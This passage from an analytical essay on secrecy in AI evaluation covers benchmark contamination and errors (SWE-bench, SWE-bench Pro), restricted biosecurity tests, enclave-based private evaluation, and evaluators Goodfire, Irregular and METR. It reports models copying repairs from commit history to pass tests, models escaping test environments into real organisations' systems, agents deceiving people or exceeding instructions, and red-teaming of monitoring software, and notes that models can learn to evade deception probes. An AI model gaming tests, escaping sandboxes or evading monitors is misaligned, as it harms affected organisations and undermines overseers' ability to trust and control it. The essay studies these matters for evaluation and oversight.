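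To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 was given the correct repair and could change tactics, and a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or their repairs. Google's model reproduced one repair almost exactly when GPT-5 gave it only the problem's ID. The transcripts OpenAI published are its strongest examples. They are good evidence that each model had seen some of the material, but they don't show how much each had seen or how much this raised its score.

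It is also unclear how much of the contamination came from releasing the benchmark. The repairs were on GitHub before anyone built SWE-bench, and the `edit_only` parameter was in Django's public release notes. A developer that had never downloaded the benchmark could have trained on both. Putting the problems and answers together in one file surely made exposure more likely, but a secret test built from the same public code would have shared much of this weakness.

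Because the test was released, Epoch AI can run it without a contract with OpenAI. It uses the 484 problems that it could get to work reliably on its own computers, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Still, publication didn't expose the flaws quickly. OpenAI's audit came a year and a half after the release, about as long as Epoch took to announce the errors in FrontierMath. Careful review of hundreds of software problems is expensive, and releasing a test doesn't fund that work.

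### SWE-bench Pro: one public part and two private ones

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides 1,865 problems into three sets with different rules.

| Set | Problems | Source of the code | Who has the problems | Are scores public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone | Yes |
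| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases | Scale | Yes |

The programmers who wrote the open-source code, or their employers, hold the copyright, not Scale. They license the code under "copyleft" terms, which let anyone use and change it but require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. Scale chose these projects because it expected AI developers to avoid training on code with this condition. The deterrent is only legal, since developers can still download the code.

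Scale got some of the commercial code from companies it had acquired and from start-ups its employees had founded, and bought the rest from outside firms. Deng and colleagues say they can't release the code for legal reasons. Buying a codebase doesn't necessarily give the buyer the right to publish it, so Scale may be as constrained by its suppliers' terms as Epoch is by OpenAI's.

Early scores were lower on the commercial set. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.3% of the public problems and 14.9% of the commercial ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. By the formula applied to FrontierMath above, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points between sets of this size, so GPT-5's drop is probably real, but Claude's could be due to chance. A similar gap remained in 2026, when the software vendor Morph listed the leading model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, at 61.5%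 on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial one.

Contamination is only one possible cause of the lower scores. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* presents them as a more realistic measure of how models handle unfamiliar code, but Deng and colleagues attribute them to the greater complexity of business software. Both could be true, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The held-out set would be much better for this purpose, because Scale built it from the same kind of code as the public set. It is also large. With 731 public problems and 858 held-out ones, a gap of 4 or 5 points between the scores would be statistically significant, compared with about 13 points for FrontierMath's original 50 held-out problems. The true threshold for Scale's sets is somewhat higher, because problems from the same project tend to be easy or hard together. But Scale doesn't plan to publish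 held-out scores on its leaderboards, so outsiders can't see the design's most informative comparison, even though publishing one score per model would reveal none of the problems.

Even that comparison would miss training on the underlying projects. Scale keeps its selection of held-out problems secret, but the projects they come from are on the public internet. A model trained on all 23 open-source projects would have an unfair advantage on both sets, and its two scores would still match.

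OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it, on 8 July 2026 according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, five to a problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the instructions asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two.

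The errors could raise scores as well as lower them. The best pass rate OpenAI cites is 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 problems. If 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests are so lenient that they accept half-finished repairs, but the engineers gave this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the set, or about 69 problems. That leaves at least 36 passes on problems that were broken in some other way, such as demanding something the instructions left out. A model could pass those by guessing well, remembering the original repair or finding it somewhere.

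Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because models had copied the correct repair from the project's commit history, the record of every change programmers had made to the code. A model can do this without having seen the repair in training, so it is different from contamination. The test's makers could fix this fault in the test environment without writing new problems. After Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

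All these checks covered only the public set. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, has also tested many models on those 731 problems with the same setup, and found and fixed faults in the software it used, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Nobody outside Scale can audit the other 1,134 problems in the same way. Scale made them by the same process, so they probably don't have many fewer errors. The commercial set may be less contaminated, but users have to trust Scale about its quality.

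### The Virology Capabilities Test: closed to the public, open to developers

Practical knowledge of viruses, unlike a repair to Django, could help someone make a weapon, and SecureBio, a US non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, doesn't post its Virology Capabilities Test for anyone to download. SecureBio and its co-authors wrote the test to find out how much a model knows about laboratory work with viruses, and they left out explicitly hazardous material. The version that the AI company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, of which 172 require the model to interpret an image.

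Each question lists several statements, and a model is marked correct only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With five statements there are 32 possible selections, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. Human experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images, which is well above chance, but a model could beat that score and still get most questions wrong.

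Current models have passed the human reference score on a companion test, SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. It has 200 questions about routine laboratory work and uses the same marking rule. SecureBio says a score of 33% beats the median expert. Reflection ran the test on its own model, Beam, and 12 other open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Scores ranged from 43.2% to 59.3%, and Beam scored 48.5%. Reflection cautions that these scores don't show whether a model would make someone more successful in a laboratory.

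Scores on the virology test are also harder to interpret because Reflection counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that often refuses could therefore score low even if it is able to answer many of the questions. For an open-weight model, that low score would be falsely reassuring, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

Reflection ran the virology test itself, so it must have had the questions and, since a program marked the answers, almost certainly the answer key as well. Keeping the test off the web makes it harder for a would-be attacker to get, but this is a separate protection from withholding it from developers. A developer that holds the files can still train on them, so outsiders have to trust it not to, much as they do with FrontierMath.

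SecureBio and CAIS restrict access to a related dataset, a collection of biology papers for testing "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model. On the request form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, applicants give their name and institutional affiliations and those of every collaborator who might see the data. They agree not to share it with anyone else without explicit permission. The form's instructions are to send an email if the dataset hasn't arrived within 24 hours, which suggests that any background check is brief.

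A determined liar could probably get through a process like this, but it still leaves a record of who received the files, which a public download doesn't. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security takes a similar position on biological data in general. She told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that people shouldn't post the data anonymously. According to Axios, some developers have deliberately left virology out of their training data, but if the data is online, someone else can train the finished model on it. A virology test published with expert answers would be a small but unusually well-checked addition to the data available online.

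### Questions the developer can't read

Keeping a test secret from the developer is difficult, because the evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's computers in readable form. The developer could avoid this by giving the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, but weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Thirty authors led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, know of no case in which an outside evaluator has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark.

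MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a pilot in the summer of 2026 that was meant to get around the problem. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model. AVERI is headed by Miles Brundage, lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*. The questions came from AILuminate, a suite of prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons uses to test whether models give harmful answers. AVERI used prompts that MLCommons holds in reserve so that it can rotate them into the test.

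An old puzzle illustrates the method. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could write a short program that takes both figures and prints only the name of the richer person. If both have read the program and are sure the computer will run only that program, each can safely type in a number. In the pilot, the secrets were one side's model weights and the other side's questions.

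The computer in this case was an enclave, a protected machine whose hardware encrypts the memory while a program is running, so that even the company operating it can't read what is inside. The design works as follows:

1. Google and AVERI each submit the code they need, Google to run the model and AVERI to handle the questions and answers.
2. Each side may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets. The blacked-out parts may use only operations on an agreed list, and none of those can reach the network. A checking program confirms this. AVERI can then approve code that it can't fully read, because it knows that the code has no way to send the questions out.
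3. Both sides approve the code and agree who will receive the results. The enclave doesn't run until they have both done so.
4. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed statement of exactly what software it is running, which each side can compare with what it approved.
5. Google sends in the encrypted weights and AVERI the encrypted questions. The model answers them inside the enclave.
6. AVERI alone decrypts the answers, and then grades them.

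The pilot fell short of this design. Rewriting Google's software so that AVERI could check all of it proved too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some Google code that hadn't been fully inspected. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders can't rebuild the operating system that Google supplied for the enclave. AVERI was therefore relying on Google for part of the proof that Google couldn't read the questions. It also had to trust the chipmakers, Intel and Nvidia. Encryption alone doesn't show that the weights in the enclave are those of the model that Google's customers use.

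Google had to trust the same chips to protect its weights. It also had to trust AVERI's judgement, because a developer that can't read the questions can't point out that one is ambiguous or that the grader marked a reasonable answer as harmful. SWE-bench shows how common such faults are.

The pilot shows that the method can work on a commercial model. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with five rows of a biology dataset. But the 2026 model fitted on a single chip, and larger models need many chips working together, which is the planned next step. Citing Nvidia's measurements, the paper puts the extra computation at under 5%. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and in people reviewing code. Google had little reason to cheat, because the model was inexpensive and nobody was going to publish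 its score, so the pilot is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a developer with a lot to lose.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and no score for the model reached the public. An enclave protects the questions and weights, but the parties choose in advance where the results go, and they could have chosen a public leaderboard.

The enclave does keep private questions usable for longer. If AVERI had sent its prompts to Google in the ordinary way, MLCommons would have had to assume that Google had them. If the enclave works as intended, MLCommons can reuse the prompts on Google's next model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used the method for a second evaluation, with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

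An earlier OpenMined project protected only the developer's data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, played the developer and held a private training dataset of over 200,000 documents. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, the evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real data but none of its contents. The evaluator then wrote a search program, tried it on the mock data and submitted it. EleutherAI read and approved the program, ran it on the real documents and reviewed the results before releasing a summary.

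The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless microbes as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The search for a common soil bacterium found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of what it returned was relevant. For influenza, the figures were 57% and 21%. A better search method would help, but an evaluator that can't see the documents has trouble telling how many relevant ones it has missed.

The same procedure could, in principle, check for contamination directly by searching a developer's training data for the items in a test. But the developer reads the search program, which would contain those items. The evaluator also has to trust the developer to run the search honestly on the full dataset, and OpenMined listed verification of this as future work. An enclave could help with both problems, but it would require the same legal and engineering work as the Google pilot.

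### Does the argument for secrecy work?

The argument for keeping test items secret has three premises, all at least partly true: published items end up in training data, a model trained on them gets a meaningless score, and some items would help an attacker. But these premises support a narrower conclusion than that the test should be kept secret.

SWE-bench Verified supports the premise that releasing a test leads to contamination, although much of its material was public before the test was released. Test makers can reduce the risk by password-protecting the files or by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and filter it out of their training data. OpenAI recommends both measures, which guard against accidental contamination but don't stop a developer from deliberately training on the test to get a better score.

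A stronger reply is to rotate the items, regularly replacing old ones with new. Training on the old items then doesn't help much, provided that the new ones differ enough. But writing new items takes work, and they have to be as hard as the old ones, or a change in a model's score may only reflect a change in the test. This is manageable for AILuminate, whose items are short prompts, but much less so for FrontierMath, where a mathematician may need days to solve a single problem.

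Contamination comes in degrees and doesn't always make a score meaningless. A large, well-matched held-out set can show how bad it is. Errors in the test items can distort a score just as much, and OpenAI could find the ones in SWE-bench Pro only because it had the files. Secrecy protects a test against contamination but makes errors harder to find, so a secret test isn't automatically more accurate than a public one.

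Delayed release deals with much of this. The maker keeps items private while they are in use and publishes them when it retires them, ideally on a schedule set in advance by contract. Outsiders can then check old scores and learn something about the items that are still secret. Suppose a maker retires 100 items chosen at random from a large test, and reviewers find that 30 are broken. The error rate in the whole test is then probably between 21% and 39%. Even this rough estimate would have been enough to warn users of SWE-bench Pro without revealing any item still in use. The choice has to be random, because a maker that picks which items to retire could leave out the broken ones.

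Rotating test questions or delaying their release doesn't resolve the worry about attackers, because a dangerous laboratory instruction is still dangerous after the question is retired. The maker of a hazardous test may therefore never be able to publish its old items. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it applies to few tests. It doesn't justify Scale withholding its held-out programming problems, for instance, or OpenAI withholding mathematics problems.

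It also doesn't apply to the harness and the marking rules, even for a hazardous test. When Reflection ran the virology questions, the harness told models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where "$LETTERS" stood for the options they had chosen. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the marking program treated their answers as missing. Reflection removed the dollar sign before marking and described the fix in its report, so others running such a test can learn about the fault without seeing a virology question.

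## Safety tools as commercial products: Goodfire and Irregular

A company may keep a safety tool private because it needs the money from selling it, even when publishing the tool would do no harm. Goodfire sells interpretability software, and Irregular runs hacking tests on unreleased AI models. Both companies have venture capital funding and work for leading AI developers.

### How toolmakers earn money

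Many evaluators charge a fee for each engagement. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, with a turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours. Customers who need results that quickly are paying for staff as well as software, so Irregular could probably publish part of its harness without losing business. Publishing unwelcome findings is riskier, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason not to embarrass the client. METR, a non-profit evaluator, avoids that pressure by taking no payment for its risk assessments.

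Goodfire's Silico would suit a platform subscription, which gives customers continuing access to the maker's software. Silico is an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's own models and data, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to keep its code closed, since a customer who can download it may not subscribe. The company can also benefit from giving some of it away, because researchers who learn a free tool may later persuade their employers to pay for the full one.

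Selling tasks exclusively to one developer creates a more direct incentive for secrecy. The buyer pays for something its competitors can't get, as OpenAI did with most of the FrontierMath solutions, and publication would end that advantage. A maker that sells the same tasks to several developers also has to keep them off the web, but it has a good reason to retain ownership and not give any one customer a veto. Epoch sells its verifiers on these terms.

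Developers can also use test tasks as training environments, with the harness's results as the training signal, as they can with Epoch's verifiers. The more useful the tasks are for training, the less a developer will want its rivals to have them. A company that sells both tests and training tasks has to keep the two collections separate to avoid contamination.

The largest payment may come from selling the whole company. *Staying the Course* (AI Central, 2026) counts seven acquisitions by OpenAI in the first four months of 2026, including Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing AI applications. Promptfoo had already released its core software under an open-source licence, so releasing a tool doesn't rule out a sale. But a buyer will often pay more for code that nobody else may copy. The buyer of an open tool can make later versions proprietary, but people who already have a copy generally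 keep their rights under the original licence.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The directors may therefore give a tool away even if that reduces profit, but the company's legal form doesn't require them to.

Goodfire raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic in April 2025, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline gives a lower figure.

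On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Goodfire, that will assess its models from inside the company. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse the models' internal activity. They will monitor training runs, help to debug them and look for model behaviour that OpenAI doesn't intend. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Goodfire will also "publish learnings and findings as the collaboration progresses".

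That promise has no date and doesn't specify which findings Goodfire will publish. Goodfire could fulfill it by publishing a paper on a new technique that left out any faults it had found in OpenAI's models. Apollo Research, another of the four, has committed to two reports on stated subjects.

Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, though the work may still be valuable. OpenAI's researchers can fix a fault only if they know the details, and someone watching a model's internal activity during training may notice a problem that tests of its outputs would miss. But outsiders will have to rely on what Goodfire or OpenAI publishes to learn whether OpenAI's models are safe.

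OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire, according to a report by the news site The Information, relayed in IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating safety incidents involving its models, a senior OpenAI manager proposed paying more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part in the discussions. The companies reached no deal, and Goodfire's management reportedly thought that staying independent and selling to several developers could be worth more in the long run.

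According to the same account, Anthropic invested $1 million in 2025, or 2% of that round. The stake is probably too small to give Anthropic any control, but it means a company part-owned by OpenAI's main rival is now studying OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI will want strict confidentiality terms for that reason alone.

If the sale had gone ahead, OpenAI would have owned Goodfire's code and could have decided which other developers could use it. As an independent company, Goodfire can keep selling its tools to other customers, and it has a strong reason to refuse a contract that gives OpenAI ownership of improvements to Goodfire's software. But a company that plans to sell its platform to several developers has little reason to give it to everyone.

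### Who has a claim to an interpretability method

An interpretability method, such as using a sparse autoencoder to find recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity, has four distinct parts: the general technique, the code that carries it out, a component trained on that model's activity, and the findings.

At any one point in its computation, a model's internal activity is a list of numbers, x. Single numbers in the list rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. A common way to train it is to minimise

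‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ is a number the researcher chooses. The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises having many active entries at once. If training goes well, many entries in f correspond to concepts, such as a programming language or a polite refusal. A researcher can then see which concepts are active while the model works.

| Part | Who has a claim | What release would reveal about the model |
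|---|---|---|
| General technique | Nobody, once it is public, unless someone has a patent; before that, whoever developed it | Nothing |
| Code | Goodfire for what it brought with it; the contract decides for code written on the job | Little, unless the code was adapted to OpenAI's internal systems |
| Trained component | Both sides, though OpenAI controls the model it came from | One dimension of the model's design, and something about the concepts it uses |
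| Findings | Nobody owns the facts, but confidentiality terms decide who may report them | Anything from nothing to a serious weakness |

Ownership of the trained component is the hardest to assign. Suppose a private model's activity is a list of 8,000 numbers, and Goodfire trains an autoencoder with 64,000 entries. The autoencoder would consist mostly of two grids of 8,000 by 64,000 numbers, or about a billion numbers. Anyone with the file could tell that the model's activity is 8,000 numbers long. If Goodfire had added labels and sample passages, they could also learn which concepts the model distinguishes, and the passages might come from private training data. But they couldn't rebuild the model from the file, or even use the autoencoder properly without access to the model's internal activity.

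Developers closely guard even one dimension of a model's design. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers after suspecting them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and they dispute its account. Anthropic has given METR's staff broad access to its systems but excludes model architectures from what its employees should share with them.

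Copyright probably won't settle who owns the component, because an automatic process produced its billion numbers, which may therefore have no human author. Trade-secret law and the contract matter more. OpenAI is in the stronger position because the component derives from its confidential data and presumably stays on its computers. It would be reasonable for OpenAI to keep the component and for Goodfire to keep the code and any general improvements to it.

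A report can often describe a finding without revealing details that OpenAI may want to keep secret. Models process text in a series of stages called layers, so reporting that a probe worked best at layer 40 of 96 would reveal how many layers the model has. Reporting that it worked best about two-fifths of the way through would convey nearly the same result without revealing that number.

Interpretability tools can also be contaminated. If a developer trains a model not to set off a deception probe, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect, which would make the probe's later readings falsely reassuring. SVDaily reports that Goodfire works on retraining models through their internal mechanisms as well as inspecting them. Goodfire and OpenAI would be wise to agree on which probes OpenAI may use in training and to keep some out of it.

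### Interpretability tools that anyone can use

Companies have mostly released trained components for models that anyone can download. Goodfire launched Ember, its earlier commercial platform, on 23 December 2024. Less than three weeks later, it announced free sparse autoencoders for two of Meta's Llama models. The Llama weights were already public, so releasing the autoencoders revealed no secrets about the models' design, and it let researchers try Goodfire's work. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a much larger free collection of autoencoders for DeepMind's own open-weight Gemma models.

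OpenAI made a similar choice in 2024, when its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, one of its private models. They published the technique, the training code and examples of the concepts they found, but they released trained autoencoders only for GPT-2, whose weights were already public.

Researchers can do more when the training data is public too. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, made public its whole process for post-training, the later training that shapes how a finished model behaves. Goodfire used it to study which training examples cause an unwanted behaviour and whether developers can correct that behaviour without undoing other improvements. Other groups can repeat that work and dispute it, but they won't be able to do the same with Goodfire's results at OpenAI unless OpenAI gives them access.

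Open tools don't fully make up for this. An autoencoder trained on a Llama model won't work on OpenAI's models, and a technique that works on a small open model may not work on a much larger private one. But the technique and the code carry over with some adjustment, so publishing them helps people who study private models.

### Irregular and the misconfigured tests

Irregular builds mock computer networks and measures how well AI models can break into them. It has raised $80 million. Irregular (2025) named OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, citing CNBC, reports that Irregular has about 35 employees and was valued at $450 million in 2025. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* says the UK government and Anthropic both use the company's SOLVE framework to assess cyber risk. Sequoia led the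 funding, so it has an interest in praising the company.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had got into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. The first acknowledgement was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, grouped into three incidents, in which its models had got into such systems. Its prompts told the models they had no internet access. They did have access because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company had noticed.

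OpenAI (2026) followed on 4 August and attributed its case to a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment. Meta confirmed a case the same week. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular wouldn't say whether the fault had affected other clients. In September, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google had confirmed a case involving its Gemini model. Irregular then said that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers concerned in late July.

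Irregular's August post gives few details. It attributes the issue to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company's name matched a real web domain. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three incidents involved three different scenarios, although an open internet connection could have been the common cause. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations but doesn't say how many simulations it ran. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

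Irregular says it waited to publish the post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Google's confirmation came only in September. Irregular's contracts may well have required it to wait, and a company with few customers has commercial reasons to be discreet anyway. The public learned the extent of the fault about seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The developers heard much sooner. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

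The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published a fuller report after models exceeded the limits of its own separate test that summer. According to The Record, the institute named the models, gave the number, nature and detection times of the incidents, and committed to an independent review.

Irregular doesn't seem to have lost its leading customers over the episode. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with it, and StartupCafe describes it as one of the few specialised suppliers. Developers with few alternatives can't easily punish a supplier for poor disclosure by switching to another.

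### Would open inspection have caught the faults?

If the scenario had been public, a reader might have typed the company name into a browser and noticed that it matched a real domain. Irregular says it usually checks such names but missed this one because the domain was not widely known.

The internet connection would have been harder to spot. Irregular sometimes allows controlled internet access on purpose, because real attackers have it, so someone reading its configuration files might have taken the open connection for a design choice. Someone reading only Anthropic's prompt would have had no reason to suspect that there was any access. To see the mistake, a person would have had to compare the two or test the connection. A short program that tried to contact an outside website from each machine before a test, and cancelled the test if it got through, would probably have caught it. Irregular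 and its customers could have run one without publishing anything.

Opening the transcripts to occasional spot checks wouldn't have helped much. A reviewer who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04

Anthropic did much better when it searched specifically for signs of internet access. It began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It started looking because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had broken out of a different test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's disclosure probably did more to uncover Irregular's fault than releasing Irregular's software would have. The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that public files can go unexamined for a long time.

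The security risk depends on what Irregular publishes. Scenarios and their solutions could end up in training data, and the company would then have to write new ones. They might also give an attacker a step-by-step plan, although the models in these incidents mostly used basic techniques. Raw transcripts are riskier to publish because they can contain a real victim's passwords and reveal weaknesses that the victim hasn't fixed. Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of one case and held back the others for the time being to protect the organisations affected.

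The number of incidents, their dates and the containment checks that Irregular now uses are much safer to publish. Independent security engineers could inspect the live environment under a confidentiality agreement and report publicly on whether it passed. Irregular has promised an open white paper on best practices for running such tests safely, which should help other evaluators but wouldn't by itself let outsiders check whether Irregular follows those practices.

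### What it costs to pay for release

A hypothetical company spends $1.0 million building a safety tool and could sell non-exclusive licences to four developers for $0.4 million each, or $1.6 million in total. If it released the tool publicly instead, it would sell no licences, but some users would pay for help installing and running it.

| | Four licences | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $1.6m | $0.3m |
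| Cost of building the tool | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Result | $0.6m profit | $0.7m loss |

A funder who wants the tool released has to add $0.7 million for the company to break even, or $1.3 million for it to earn the $0.6 million profit it could make from licences. The company needs $1.3 million because its income would fall from $1.6 million to $0.3 million. The development cost doesn't affect this amount, because the company bears it either way. A grant that covered only the $1.0 million of development would leave the company with a profit of $0.3 million, half as much as from licences.

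The four developers could pay the $1.3 million themselves. An equal split would cost each of them $325,000, less than the licence fee, though they might also have to pay for support. But each would be better off if the other three paid, and a fifth developer would get the tool free. Without an agreement that binds all of them, the company may find it easier to sell licences.

Delaying the release reduces the amount the funder has to pay. If each licence covers two years at $0.2 million a year and the company releases the tool after the first year, it collects $0.8 million in fees. If half the support income, $0.15 million, still comes in during the second year, the funder needs to add only $0.65 million.

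The funder also has to guess how many licences the company would have sold. If the company would have sold two instead of four, it would lose only $0.5 million in income, and a funder who paid $1.3 million would have overpaid by $0.8 million. The company knows its customers better than the funder does and has a strong incentive to predict four sales.

The sum makes sense only if the tool still works after release. If an Irregular scenario stops being a fair test once models have trained on the solution, money can't fix that, although it could pay for publishing the harness around the scenario. The obstacle with Goodfire is price, since a company that reportedly turned down more than $5 billion won't open its whole platform for an ordinary research grant. A funder could still pay it to release one method's code or additional autoencoders for public models.

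## METR: an evaluator that takes no payment for its risk assessments

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US non-profit with no paying clients, but it still depends on developers for access to their models. It accepts free use of these models and can see unreleased ones only with a developer's permission. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. Its main concern is whether developers could lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction.

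### Where the money comes from

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), RAND, a policy research institute, was to study the misuse of AI while METR tested how well models could act by themselves. METR also lists as supporters the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute, and Schmidt Sciences, which also paid for Epoch's Open Problems benchmark, among others. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

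METR announced in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Irregular has raised a similar amount, but from investors who expect a return.

METR won't take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI developers. It was less strict when Barnes wrote *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations. She said then that METR was open to money from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, people whose wealth depended on the developers' success could have supplied nearly half the budget.

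A donor can also own part of a developer without working there. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR's funding traced back to Anthropic shares that had belonged to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He said the money had passed through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Protos repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz said that his foundation holds the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares hadn't literally gone to his organisation. METR's public list of supporters names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete. Bass hasn't proved his case, but he has found a real gap in METR's donation rule. As stated on its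 website, the rule covers developers' employees and doesn't mention their investors.

### What METR could tell the public

METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude before March 2023, while it was still a team inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Its non-disclosure agreements gave it neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, so it must have needed their consent to publish its account of the work that March. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, and it didn't let the team fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). Neither company had formally agreed to consider the results when deciding on a release. METR has since said that nobody should regard the work as an audit.

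METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two versions. Readers can compare the reviews to see how Anthropic's comments affected METR's work, and judge whether METR backed down or Anthropic fixed a fault in its report.

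### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's largest assessment so far covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR carried it out in February and March 2026 to find out whether agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR published the results on 19 May.

The work had roughly these stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored their agents.
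2. METR ran six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions, including some that the companies had reported to it privately.
3. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving agent and trying to get past the company's monitoring software.
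4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
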